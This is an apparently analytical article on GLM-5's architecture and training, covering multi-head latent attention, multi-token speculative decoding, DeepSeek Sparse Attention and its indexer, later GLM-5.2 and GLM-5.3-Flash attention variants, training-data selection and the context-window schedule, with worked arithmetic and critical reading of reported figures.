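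During training and prefill, the model uses the expanded keys and values, so the cost depends on the number of heads multiplied by their size. Zeng and colleagues write that the change keeps training computation and the number of parameters constant, which is roughly right. Each head's queries and keys are a third larger, but there are a third fewer heads, so their total width is 8/9 of the original. The total width of the values probably grew. If the earlier version used DeepSeek-V3's value size of 128, the arithmetic per pair of tokens rose by about 7% and the attention parameters by 16%. The added parameters are only about 0.2% of the whole model.

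Zeng and colleagues justify the change by saying that DeepSeek chose the number of heads in DeepSeek-V3 to suit the "roofline" of the H800, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and that this number doesn't suit other chips. They cite *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek fitted each design decision to the limits of its hardware.

A roofline is a simple estimate of how fast a chip can run a given calculation:

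speed = the lower of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory speed × operations per byte)

The H800 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations and read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or roughly 300 operations per byte. Memory speed limits calculations that do fewer operations per byte than this, and arithmetic speed limits those that do more. In MLA decoding, each head does 2,176 operations (multiplications and additions) on the 1,152 bytes stored for a token, or 1.9 per byte. All heads share those bytes, so DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads reach about 240 operations per byte, which is close enough to 300 to make good use of both the arithmetic units and the memory.

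On a hypothetical chip with the H800's memory speed but half its arithmetic speed, the memory and arithmetic limits would meet at about 150 operations per byte. An MLA layer with 96 heads does about 180 operations per byte, so arithmetic would be the limit. With 64 heads, it does about 120, so memory would be the limit. Reducing the heads from 96 to 64 would save about 18% of the time on this chip. It would save almost nothing on an H800, where memory is the limit with either number of heads. Zeng and colleagues don't name the hardware they had in mind or report any timings.

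Larger heads may improve quality as well. *English (unofficial) translations of posts at kexue.fm*, a collection from a Chinese blog, describes experiments that point to three likely reasons MLA works well: larger heads, applying positions to only part of each head, and using the same stored data for keys and values. On the other hand, *GLM-4.5* reports that having more heads consistently improved reasoning scores, including on BBH, even though it didn't reduce the training loss. In Z.ai's comparison, the BBH score fell only slightly after the change, from 51.8 to 51.3, and the GSM8K score rose by 2.5 points.

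### How the model drafts and checks tokens

Even with MLA, the model needs a complete pass through all 78 layers to decode each token. **Speculative decoding** can reduce the number of these passes. A small network drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, since a transformer can process tokens in parallel once they are available as input. This pass takes longer than one for a single token, but usually much less time than several separate passes.

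GLM-5's draft network is its MTP layer. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the main model has just chosen "Paris". Drafting and checking then work as follows:

1. The software joins the main model's final vector for "is" with the embedding of "Paris". A matrix reduces these 12,288 numbers to 6,144.
2. The MTP layer processes the result with its own attention and experts. The main model's output matrix turns it into probabilities for the token after "Paris", and the software picks a comma.
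3. To draft another token, the software feeds the layer's own output vector back into it, together with the embedding of the comma. After four steps the draft might be ", which lies on".
4. The main model processes "Paris, which lies on" in one pass and computes its own prediction after each token. If it agrees with the comma and "which" but prefers "is" to "lies", the software keeps the first two tokens, adds "is" and discards the rest.

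The pass has produced three tokens instead of one. Even if the first guess is wrong, the main model still supplies one correct token, so every pass extends the text.

When the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the software accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the main model gives the token and q is the probability the MTP layer gives it. For example, it would accept a token with q = 0.8 and p = 0.6 three times out of four. After a rejection, it picks a replacement from the tokens to which the main model gives a higher probability than the MTP layer does. This rule produces each token exactly as often as the main model would on its own, so drafting affects the speed but not the quality of the output.

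DeepSeek originally added MTP mainly to improve the main model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The model gets more feedback from each text when it also has to support predictions further ahead. It works normally if users remove the MTP layer after training. DeepSeek drew on earlier work in which separate output heads predicted several tokens in parallel, but its own design predicts them one after another, so each prediction can take the previous token into account.

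### One layer trained for three steps

DeepSeek-V3 has a single multi-token prediction (MTP) layer, which was trained to predict one additional token. During training, the layer always received vectors from the main model. To draft a second token, it must use its own output as input, which it was never trained to do. Its predictions become less accurate, and the errors can build up with each further step.

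Z.ai trained three MTP steps with shared parameters. The same layer runs three times in a row, and training adjusts it to do well at every step. The configuration file confirms that the published model contains just one MTP layer, so multi-token prediction needs no more memory than in DeepSeek's design. One MTP layer of GLM-5 has about 10 billion parameters, so a separate layer for each of the three steps would take up 60 gigabytes in total at 16 bits, and each layer would need its own KV cache.

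Running the layer three times adds computation during training. Each run of the layer and the output matrix uses about 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 41 billion for the main model. Three runs therefore add about 11% to the computation per token, while a single run would add about 4%.

Zeng and colleagues compared GLM-5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 on a private set of prompts, drafting four steps ahead with both models. The average accept length was 2.76 tokens for GLM-5 and 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. By the usual convention, this number includes the token that the main model supplies itself. If every drafted token had the same chance a of being accepted, the expected length would be

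1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴

A length of 2.76 then corresponds to a chance of about 70%, and 2.55 to about 66%. GLM-5's fourth drafted token would be accepted only about a quarter of the time, so drafting much further ahead would help little.

The 8% advantage in accept length is modest, and parameter sharing may not be its only cause. The two models differ in training data and main network, and some models' output is easier to predict than others'. A better test would be to train the same model with one MTP step and with three, but Zeng and colleagues report no such comparison. Nobody outside Z.ai can repeat the measurement on the same prompts, but anyone can use the published weights to measure accept lengths on their own prompts.

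### From accept length to speed

With an accept length of 2.76, GLM-5 needs about 64% fewer passes through the main model to generate the same text. Drafting also takes time, so the speed-up is less than 2.76. Four runs of the MTP layer and output matrix use about 15% as many parameters as one pass through the main model. If time is proportional to the parameters used and checking the extra tokens takes no extra time, the speed-up is 2.76 / 1.15, or about 2.4.

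Checking adds some work in a mixture of experts, because the five tokens in a check could use up to 40 experts in a layer instead of eight, and the chips have to read the weights of all of them. Neighbouring tokens often share some experts, which reduces the amount to read. With many users at once, the chips read most of the experts anyway, but the additional arithmetic for rejected tokens starts to slow them down.

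The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the main model accepted 85% to 90% of the additional tokens when the MTP layer drafted one at a time. This would allow 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per pass, and the measured speed-up was 1.8 times, close to the theoretical gain. Longer drafts like GLM-5's probably lose more of that gain to drafting and checking.

Z.ai recommends MTP for ordinary use and turns it on in the vLLM launch command in its model card, *GLM-5*. The company also used MTP in reinforcement learning, where the system often has to wait for the slowest of many attempts at a task. When only a few attempts are still running, the chips have spare arithmetic capacity for checking drafts. Zeng and colleagues write that MTP helps these slow attempts most, but they don't say how much time it saved.

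## Sparse attention over long inputs

MLA shrinks the data that GLM-5 stores for each token, but with MLA alone, every layer would still compare each new token with all earlier ones. GLM-5 avoids most of that work with DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). In each layer, a small scoring network called the indexer picks 2,048 earlier tokens, and the main attention step reads only those.

### The cost of dense attention

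In ordinary (dense) attention, each head in each layer compares L(L + 1)/2 pairs of tokens for a text of L tokens. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs, while the work in the experts and other weight matrices only doubles.

With GLM-5's dimensions, dense attention would take 64 × (256 + 256) = 32,768 multiplications per layer for each pair of tokens during prefill, the phase in which the model processes its input. These multiplications would make up about a quarter of the model's arithmetic for a prompt of 10,000 tokens, half at about 31,000 tokens and 86% at 200,000.

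### How the indexer picks tokens

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the formula for the indexer's score. When the model is processing token t, an earlier token s gets the score

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) · ReLU(qⱼ(t) · k(s))

The sum runs over the 32 heads of GLM-5's indexer. The indexer computes a query qⱼ and a weight wⱼ for each head from the current token, and a single key k, shared by all heads, from the earlier token. Queries and keys have 128 numbers each. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. DeepSeek chose it because it is fast to compute.

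For example, an indexer might have two heads with weights 0.5 and 1. If token A's key gives products of 3 and −2 with the two queries, the negative product counts as 0, so A scores 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 1.5. If token B's products are 1 and 2, it scores 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5 and ranks above A.

The software keeps the 2,048 tokens that the indexer scores highest. The main attention step then computes weights for these tokens from its own queries and keys, without using the indexer's scores. All 64 attention heads in a layer must share one selection, but every layer makes a new selection for every token.

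If a text has fewer than 2,048 tokens, DSA selects all of them and gives the same result as dense attention. SGLang, a program for serving language models, switches to dense attention by default when it reads inputs below that length.

DSA doesn't shrink the KV cache, because a later token may select one that all earlier tokens skipped. The cache grows slightly, since the indexer's key adds 128 numbers per token and layer to MLA's 576. At one byte per number, the indexer's keys take up 10 KB per token across all layers, on top of the 90 KB for MLA.

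### Counting the saving at 200,000 tokens

The table shows how many multiplications GLM-5 needs to generate one token after 200,000 earlier ones. During decoding, MLA needs 69,632 multiplications for each token it reads. An indexer needs 32 × 128 for its products and 32 more for the weights.

| | Per token read | Tokens read | Per layer | All 78 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense MLA | 69,632 | 200,000 | 13.9 billion | 1,086 billion |
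| DSA: indexer | 4,128 | 200,000 | 0.83 billion | 64 billion |
| DSA: main attention | 69,632 | 2,048 | 0.14 billion | 11 billion |
| DSA: total | | | 0.97 billion | 76 billion |

At 200,000 tokens, DSA does about one-fourteenth as much arithmetic as dense attention. Its main attention step does the same amount of arithmetic at that length as at 3,000 tokens, but the indexer still scans the whole text and accounts for 85% of DSA's total. The indexer does more arithmetic than the main attention step once the input exceeds about 35,000 tokens. DeepSeek can run the indexer in FP8, which makes each operation faster.

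The technical report *GLM-5* gives a much smaller saving. It states that DSA reduces attention computation "by roughly 1.5-2×" for long sequences, and that Z.ai can handle 128,000 tokens at half the GPU cost. The report doesn't include the method behind these figures, but they look more like measurements of the whole system than counts of attention arithmetic. By the same kind of count, reading a whole prompt of 128,000 tokens takes about 2.9 times fewer multiplications with DSA, including the work in the experts.

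Memory traffic further narrows the gap between DSA and dense attention. To generate a token after 200,000 others, a system with 8-bit weights reads about 40 GB of weights and, with dense attention, another 18 GB of cache. DSA cuts the 18 GB to about 2 GB, but this reduces the total by a factor of only 1.4. When many users share the same pass over the weights, the cache makes up more of the traffic and the saving can approach a factor of eight. Sorting the scores and fetching scattered tokens also take time, which a count of multiplications doesn't include. A real saving of 1.5 to 2 times is therefore plausible, but it depends heavily on the hardware and the number of users.

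### Adding DSA to a finished model

Z.ai trained GLM-5 with dense attention, then converted it to sparse attention at the end of mid-training, following DeepSeek's two-stage recipe. This approach avoids training a sparse model from scratch.

The indexer needs its own training signal. A small change in a score usually leaves the selection as it was, so the error in predicting the next token gives no indication of how to adjust the indexer. DeepSeek trains it to imitate dense attention instead. For each token t, the software adds up the attention weights from all heads and rescales them to sum to 1. This gives a target pₜ, and the indexer's loss measures how far its own scores are from it:

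loss = Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ softmax(Iₜ)), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ pₛ log(pₛ / qₛ)

If dense attention puts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens and the indexer's scores convert to weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is 0.18. The loss is zero only when the two sets of weights match.

In the **warm-up** stage, the model still uses dense attention, and training updates only the indexers. Z.ai ran 1,000 steps, each with 14 sequences of 202,752 tokens, for a total of 2.8 billion tokens. DeepSeek's warm-up also took 1,000 steps and used 2.1 billion tokens, but Z.ai's maximum learning rate of 0.005 was five times DeepSeek's.

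The **sparse adaptation** stage turns on token selection and trains the whole model. The main model learns from next-token prediction, while the indexer still learns only from its imitation loss, which in DeepSeek's recipe now covers just the selected tokens. That loss doesn't include important tokens the indexer leaves out, so the warm-up probably has to get most of the ranking right.

DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens for sparse adaptation, about 47 times as many as the 20 billion Z.ai used. Both stages of GLM-5's conversion together used less than 0.1% as many tokens as the 28.5 trillion Z.ai used to train the base model. Zeng and colleagues report that this was enough to match the dense model but don't explain why DeepSeek used so many more. DeepSeek may not have needed that many. Its paper includes no test of a shorter run, and some of the tokens may have served as general further training.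 Z.ai itself used 150 billion tokens in a trial on a far smaller model.

### GLM-5 before and after the conversion

Zeng and colleagues compare the dense and sparse base models on four tests with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

| Test | What the model has to do | Dense MLA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-NIAH | Find several unrelated facts hidden in long text | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MV-NIAH | Find all the values hidden under one name | 95.5 | 97.0 |
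| SQuAD | Answer a question from one passage | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA | Answer a question by combining passages | 66.3 | 63.0 |

The average rises from 85.4 to 86.5, but the score falls by 3.3 points on HotpotQA, the only one of the four benchmarks that requires the model to connect separate pieces of evidence. The second piece may have little obvious connection to the question until the model has found the first, so an indexer could easily rank it too low. Later layers make new selections and may recover it.

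The drop could also be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues don't give the number of questions, but if each test had 500, 3.3 points would be about one standard error. The gain on SQuAD would be harder to explain by chance, but it may come from the extra training on long texts rather than from sparse attention.

Zeng and colleagues report that after supervised fine-tuning on the same data, the two models had nearly the same training loss and tied on benchmarks, but they show only the loss curves, not the benchmark scores. DeepSeek had similar results with its own conversion. *DeepSeek-V3.2* cites an outside test of long-context reasoning, AA-LCR, in which the sparse model scored four points higher than its dense predecessor.

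### The alternatives Z.ai tested

Z.ai also tried several kinds of attention that need less computation on GLM-9B, an older model with 40 layers and grouped-query attention. In each case, half of the layers kept full attention.

Two versions used sliding windows, in which a layer attends only to the most recent tokens (4,096 in Z.ai's first test). One alternated windowed and full layers, and the other used a search to choose which layers could work with a window. Without further training, alternating the layers lowered the score on RULER, a collection of synthetic long-text tests, from 75.28 to 6.51 at 128,000 tokens. The searched pattern scored 53.95 with the same number of windowed layers, so some layers evidently matter much more than others for using distant tokens.

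The other two versions used linear attention, which replaces the list of stored keys and values with a matrix S of fixed size. In its simplest form, each token updates the matrix and then reads from it:

S ← S + vkᵀ, output = Sq

The layer does the same amount of computation per token at position 200,000 as at position 200. But it has to store information from all the tokens it has processed in a fixed number of entries, so older information becomes less precise. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) reduces this problem by learning which stored information to fade and which to overwrite. Z.ai's variant, SimpleGDN, removes the gates and a small convolution and directly reuses the trained query, key and value matrices, so it adds no parameters.

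Z.ai trained all four versions on another 190 billion tokens with inputs of 64,000 tokens. The table shows some of the results. In RepoQA, the model has to find a function in a code repository from a description, and in HELMET-ICL it learns a task from many examples in the prompt.

| GLM-9B version | RULER, 64K | RULER, 128K | RepoQA, 128K | HELMET-ICL, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 85.35 | 75.28 | 65.83 | 77.36 |
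| Alternating windows | 65.94 | 44.93 | 39.33 | 63.52 |
| Searched window pattern | 83.72 | 69.59 | 51.17 | 74.60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 76.76 | 64.00 | 56.17 | 74.84 |
| SimpleGDN | 81.76 | 67.03 | 58.50 | 81.84 |

The smallest losses at 128,000 tokens are 5.69 points on RULER and 7.33 on RepoQA, though Zeng and colleagues describe them as losses of "up to" those amounts. The two figures come from different methods. The searched pattern, which does best on RULER, loses 14.66 points on RepoQA. SimpleGDN is the most balanced of the four methods and beats full attention on HELMET-ICL.

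Z.ai tested DSA separately on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion parameters and MLA. The warm-up alone lowered its RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 79.21 to 71.35. Training the whole model on 150 billion tokens brought the score back to within 0.35 points of the dense version's, and at 64,000 tokens the sparse model scored 1.72 points higher than the dense one.

These results favour DSA, particularly as it replaced dense attention in every layer rather than half of them. But the methods were tested on different models, GLM-9B and GLM-4.7-Flash, which differ in size, attention design and training. A direct test would convert the same model with each method and report the serving cost as well as the scores.

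### Is DSA lossless by construction?

Zeng and colleagues call DSA "lossless by construction", because it reaches token-level sparsity "without discarding any long-range dependencies". This is fair in one sense, because every earlier token stays in the cache at full detail and can be among the 2,048 selected. A sliding window, by contrast, rules out distant tokens in advance, and linear attention merges them.

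For a single token in a single layer, however, DSA does discard information. At 200,000 tokens it reads about 1% of the text. Suppose the selected tokens would have received a share m of a head's attention weight under dense attention. Let a be the weighted average of their values and b the weighted average of all the others. Then

dense output = m·a + (1 − m)·b

DSA output = a

difference = (1 − m)(a − b)

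The difference disappears only if the other tokens had no weight or would have given the same average. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 10,000 relevant tokens, m can be at most about 0.2. This might happen when a user asks the model to count or summarise thousands of similar entries in a log. Benchmarks that hide a few facts in a long text do little to test this limit.

Z.ai's own warm-up experiment contradicts the claim. The main weights of GLM-4.7-Flash did not change during the warm-up, so the 7.86-point drop came from attending only to the selected tokens. Even at 32,000 tokens, the score fell from 92.96 to 90.09. Further training then adapted the model to this restriction. DSA is close to lossless on the available tests because of that training, with HotpotQA as a possible exception.

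### Reducing the indexer's work

At long input lengths, the indexer takes the largest share of DSA's computation, and researchers spent much of 2026 trying to reduce it. One approach uses the fact that neighbouring layers tend to pick the same tokens. In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and Z.ai, found that adjacent layers shared 70% to 100% of their selected tokens in a 30-billion-parameter DSA model they had made from GLM-4.7-Flash. They therefore kept the indexer in some layers and had the others reuse the most recent selection. Each layer still computes its own attention weights over the selected tokens.

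Removing three quarters of the indexers cut the time to read a 200,000-token prompt from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds and sped up generation for a single user from 58 to 86 tokens per second. Removing half instead cut the reading time to 13.7 seconds. Both reductions imply that the full set of indexers took about 60% of the original 19.5 seconds.

The choice of which indexers to keep matters. Bai and colleagues used a greedy search that removes one indexer at a time, always the one whose removal hurts next-token prediction least. They tested this on GLM-5 itself, without retraining it. In GraphWalks, one of the five tests in the average, the model must follow links through a large network described in the prompt.

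| GLM-5 version | Average of five long-context tests | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|
| All indexers | 78.4 | 92.7 |
| Every second indexer | 78.1 | 90.2 |
| Half, chosen by search | 78.7 | 90.8 |
| Every fourth indexer | 72.7 | 74.9 |
| A quarter, chosen by search | 78.0 | 90.3 |

With a quarter of its indexers, GLM-5 read and generated text at least 1.3 times as fast beyond 100,000 tokens. The searched patterns barely change the average score, but they lower the GraphWalks score by about two points in both cases. Like HotpotQA, where there was also a small loss, GraphWalks involves several connected steps, but two tests are too few to establish a trend.

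The search becomes unnecessary if the model trains with shared selections. Bai and colleagues had each remaining indexer imitate the attention of all n layers that would use its selection. Because the indexer's output q is the same for all of them, this amounts to imitating their average p̄:

(1/n) Σₗ KL(pₗ ‖ q) = KL(p̄ ‖ q) + a constant

After this training, the 30-billion-parameter model had a long-context average of 50.6 with every fourth indexer kept, compared with 51.0 with all of them. Without the training, the averages were 43.0 and 50.2.

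Other methods change different parts of the indexer. *HISA* (2026) replaces the scan of every token with a hierarchical search and leaves the main attention step unchanged. *LatentIndex* (2026) shares the indexer's keys between layers but lets each layer make its own selection. Attention normally can't start until the indexer has finished. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lets a layer use the selection from the previous indexer layer, so the next scan can run at the same time as attention. This can be combined with removing some indexers, since it hides the latency of the remaining scans.

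### GLM-5.2 and the million-token window

GLM-5.2 adopted shared selections in June 2026 under the name IndexShare. It also has a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, about five times GLM-5's. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* lists a configuration in which each layer with an indexer is followed by three that reuse its selection. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, notes a few exceptions at the start of the network.

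For GLM-5.2, Z.ai removed the indexers from 57 of the 78 main layers, leaving 21. This count follows from the published checkpoints, since GLM-5.2's has 534,198,528 fewer values than GLM-5's, which is exactly 57 indexers of 9,371,904 parameters each.

Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5*, reports that this change cuts operations per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of one million tokens. The counting method above gives about 390 billion multiplications with all the indexers and 142 billion with 21, a ratio of 2.7, so the claim is sound. At 200,000 tokens, the same change would cut operations by a factor of only 1.7.

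Raschka points out that users shouldn't expect the model to run 2.9 times as fast, because data transfers and other work also take time. IndexShare also saves little memory. At 16 bits per number, the MLA cache for a full window takes about 94 GB per conversation, regardless of how many indexers the model has.

Z.ai introduced the sharing pattern during mid-training, on sequences of 128,000 tokens, so the remaining indexers could adapt to the layers that use them. It also raised the base of the position rotation from 1 million to 8 million, according to SemiAnalysis. A larger base slows the slower rotations further, which helps the model distinguish positions across a longer text.

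The multi-token prediction layer also reuses selections, running its indexer for the first drafted token and keeping the result for the later ones. Together with changes to the cache, the training loss and the rule for accepting drafts, this raised the average accept length from 4.56 to 5.47 tokens. Neither number is comparable with GLM-5's 2.76, which was measured with four drafted tokens and so could not exceed five. GLM-5.3 kept GLM-5.2's base model and therefore the same attention design.

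### Linear and sparse attention in GLM-5.3-Flash

GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, handles a million tokens with a different mix of layers. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 34 layers with Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, and 11 with MLA and DSA. According to Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the linear layers mainly capture local connections, while the sparse layers retrieve relevant information from the whole text.

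In the 11 sparse layers, a technique called IndexPool combines every four indexer keys into one weighted average. For a million tokens, the indexer compares about 262,000 keys instead of 1,048,576. The ranking is coarser, however, because four neighbouring tokens share one key.

Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3-Flash needs 3.0 times less attention computation per head and layer than GLM-5.3, and that its KV cache is 4.4 times smaller per layer, both on average. Most of the memory saving comes from the linear layers, whose fixed-size matrices don't grow with the text. If the sparse layers store about as much per token as GLM-5.3's, having only 11 of them among 45 layers accounts for a factor of 4.1. GLM-5.3 has 78 layers, so the entire cache of GLM-5.3-Flash should be about 7.7 times smaller, or roughly 12 GB instead of 94 GB for a full context window.

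This is a change of direction, since Z.ai had rejected linear attention for GLM-5 only months earlier. In the GLM-9B experiments, Z.ai replaced layers in a model already trained with full attention, and Zeng and colleagues attributed the losses to that conversion. For GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai combined the hybrid design with a new pre-training corpus of 30 trillion tokens and made the remaining attention layers sparse rather than dense. Z.ai describes the resulting base model as competitive with GLM-5's on most benchmarks. Because so much changed at once, those scores can't show whether the linear layers reduced accuracy on long texts, or by how much.

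## The training text and the growth of the context window

Sparse attention reduces the computation needed to process long inputs, but Z.ai also had to train GLM-5 on long texts before the model could use them well. It did this only near the end of training. The table lists the stages that Zeng and colleagues describe and how many full-length sequences each stage's tokens would fill.

| Stage | Sequence length | Tokens | Share of total | Full-length sequences |
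|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4K | 27 trillion | 94.6% | 6.6 billion |
| Mid-training, first part | 32K | 1 trillion | 3.5% | 31 million |
| Mid-training, second part | 128K | 500 billion | 1.8% | 3.8 million |
| Mid-training, third part | 200K | 50 billion | 0.2% | 250,000 |

The stages add up to 28.55 trillion tokens, which Z.ai reports as 28.5 trillion. The later conversion to sparse attention added only about 0.02 trillion. Nearly 95% of the training text came in pieces of about 3,000 English words or fewer.

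GLM-5 trained on 24% more text than GLM-4.5, which used 23 trillion tokens, and has twice as many parameters. The number of training tokens per active parameter hardly changed, from about 720 in GLM-4.5 to 710 in GLM-5. However, each expert was trained on fewer tokens. GLM-5 uses eight of its 256 experts for each token, so each expert processed about 0.9 trillion tokens on average. The average for GLM-4.5's 160 smaller experts was 1.15 trillion.

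### Selecting web pages

Z.ai collected web text for GLM-5 by building on the methods it had used for GLM-4.5. Most of GLM-4.5's pre-training documents were English and Chinese web pages. According to the paper *GLM-4.5*, Z.ai grouped the pages by quality score, discarded the lowest-scoring group and repeated pages from the better ones. It trained the model on the best group more than three times.

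Many high-scoring pages were mass-produced from templates, like a site with a nearly identical page for every town. MinHash, a standard method that finds near-copies by comparing short strings of words, missed them. Z.ai therefore added SemDedup, which converts each page into a vector representing its meaning and removes pages whose vectors are almost the same.

For GLM-5, Z.ai added two classifiers, small models that sort documents. One is a quality classifier modelled on DataComp-LM, a research project that compares ways of selecting training text. It uses vectors that represent meaning, and it found good pages that the existing classifiers had missed.

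Quality filtering can discard facts that appear only on poorly written pages, such as the station opening dates in an amateur history of a branch railway. Z.ai therefore trained the other classifier, "World Knowledge", on Wikipedia entries and examples labelled by a language model, and used it to recover informative pages from the medium and low quality groups. Zeng and colleagues don't say how much text either classifier added.

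### Code, mathematics and science

For GLM-5's code collection, Z.ai downloaded newer copies of the main code-hosting sites and gathered more web pages that contain code. After Z.ai removed near-copies, the collection had 28% more unique tokens. Code's share of the training text may have grown by more or less than that, because Z.ai repeats good files and drops poor ones.

The method for selecting code stayed the same. Models trained for individual programming languages rate each file as high, medium or low quality. Z.ai uses the high-rated files more often and excludes the low-rated ones. For GLM-5, Z.ai trained these models for more of the less common languages, including Scala, Swift and Lua. It also improved the software that detects a file's language and corrected mismatched metadata in files from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code.

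GLM-4.5 was trained on all its source code with fill-in-the-middle. This technique moves a section from the middle of a file to the end, so the model predicts the section from the code before and after it. This is useful training for inserting code into existing files, which programmers do more often than writing files from top to bottom.

For mathematics and science, Z.ai improved the software that extracts text from web pages, books and papers. It then used language models to score each document's educational content and kept only the highest-scoring documents. It scored long documents in chunks and combined the results, because a single score can mislead when a book has only a few excellent chapters.

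Zeng and colleagues write that they filtered the mathematics and science text for pre-training to "strictly avoid" synthetic, AI-generated and template-based text. They give no reason, but AI-written solutions can contain errors, and template exercises repeat the same problem with different numbers. No filter can recognise all AI-written text, so some probably remains. The rule applied only to this part of the pre-training data, and mid-training deliberately included synthetic data.

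### Repositories, bug reports and fixes

Mid-training taught the model to work with material longer than 4,000 tokens. A software repository often has hundreds of files, and a function defined in one file may only make sense together with the files that use it. Z.ai joined files from the same repository into one sequence so the model could learn these connections.

It did the same with GitHub issues, where users report problems, and pull requests, where programmers propose changes. A training sequence might contain an issue about a program that crashes on empty files, the source files that read the input, and the pull request that adds the missing check. If the pull request comes last, predicting its tokens trains the model to write a fix based on the issue and the existing code.

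Z.ai collected about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests for GLM-5. It accepted more repositories than before but filtered individual issues more strictly, which makes sense because an obscure project can have a well-described bug and a clean fix. It also added more of the relevant source files to each pair. After filtering, this part of the data had about 160 billion unique tokens. If all 10 million pairs remained, the average pair had around 16,000 tokens, four times the length of a pre-training sequence.

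Where documents are cut matters more in mid-training than in pre-training, because a cut could separate an issue from its fix. In GLM-4.5's pre-training, Z.ai cut documents off wherever a sequence was full, because it considered random cuts a useful form of variation. For mid-training, it used best-fit packing, which arranges whole documents to fill the sequences with as few cuts as possible. GLM-5's mid-training builds on the same framework.

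The data also included synthetic agent runs, and Z.ai increased their share in the later stages. Zeng and colleagues don't say how many runs there were or which models produced them.

### Practice in looking far back

Z.ai took long documents from books, academic papers and the general collection. It filtered them by length, duplication and perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Very high perplexity can indicate garbled text, and very low perplexity can indicate repetition.

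Long documents alone give a model limited practice in using distant information, because the last few paragraphs are often enough to predict the next word. Z.ai therefore also constructed texts in which the useful information is far away. One technique was interleaved packing of very similar texts. For example, two articles about suspension bridges, A and B, might be split and arranged as A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3. To predict A3, the model has to use A1 and A2 without confusing the two bridges, even though B2 is closer. The aim was to reduce the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models fail to use information far from both ends of a long input.

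At the 200K stage, Z.ai added a small amount of data based on several variants of MRCR, an OpenAI test of recall in long conversations. In MRCR, a user makes several nearly identical requests, such as for a poem about the same animal, and later asks the model to repeat the second poem word for word. Because GLM-5 was trained on this format, a high MRCR score would be weaker evidence of good general recall.

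Zeng and colleagues report that the 200K stage also improved results on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but they give no scores. The stage added new kinds of data as well as longer sequences, so the improvement may not come from the longer sequences.

The rotation that encodes word order also has to cover long distances. Each pair of GLM-5's 64 position numbers turns at its own speed. With each token, pair i (from 0 to 31) turns by this angle:

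angle = base^(−2i/64)

With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair makes a full turn every 47,000 tokens or so. It would turn more than four times in a text of 200,000 tokens, so very different distances would give it the same angle. A base of 1,000,000 lengthens the full turn to about 4.1 million tokens. Z.ai made this change to GLM-4.5 when it extended the sequences to 32K, and SemiAnalysis lists the same base for GLM-5.

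### GLM-4.6 already had a 200K window

Zeng and colleagues compare GLM-5's context window with GLM-4.5's, which makes the increase look more recent than it was. Z.ai introduced the longer window with GLM-4.6, more than four months before GLM-5.

| Model | Release | Context window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 131,072 |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 202,752 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 202,752 |
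| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 202,752 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 1,048,576 |

Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-4.6* gives an output limit of 128K tokens, the same as for GLM-4.7 and GLM-5. The *GLM-4.6* page for Xinference, which is software for running language models, gives the exact context window as 202,752 tokens. Alibaba Cloud lists the same figure for GLM-4.7, and NVIDIA lists it for GLM-5.

Hosting services can set lower limits than the model's own. Alibaba Cloud's service accepted at most 169,984 tokens of input for GLM-4.7 and returned at most 16,384. GLM-5 had the same context window as GLM-4.7, but sparse attention reduced the computation needed to use it.

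Much less is known about the training behind GLM-5.2's million-token window. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the data and methods specific to that model as undisclosed. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026), a page for its packaged version of the model, repeats the figure of 28.5 trillion tokens for the whole GLM-5 series. It is therefore unclear how many more tokens Z.ai used to extend the window.

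### The learning rate

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters. For GLM-5, Z.ai raised it from 0 to 0.0002 at the start of pre-training, then lowered it along a cosine curve:

rate = 0.00004 + ½ × 0.00016 × (1 + cos(πt))

Here t runs from 0 at the peak to 1 at the end of pre-training. The learning rate fell slowly at first, reached 0.00012 halfway and levelled off towards 0.00004. In mid-training, it fell linearly from 0.00004 to 0.00001, and it stayed there when Z.ai trained the whole model with sparse attention.

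*GLM-4.5* states that Z.ai scales the Muon optimizer's updates to a typical size of 0.2 before multiplying them by the learning rate, and GLM-5 uses the same setting. At the peak rate, a typical weight therefore moves by about 0.2 × 0.0002 = 0.00004 per step. By the end of mid-training, it moves by a twentieth of that.

GLM-5 uses the same batch size as GLM-4.5, 64 million tokens per step, so pre-training takes a little over 420,000 steps and the 200K stage about 780.

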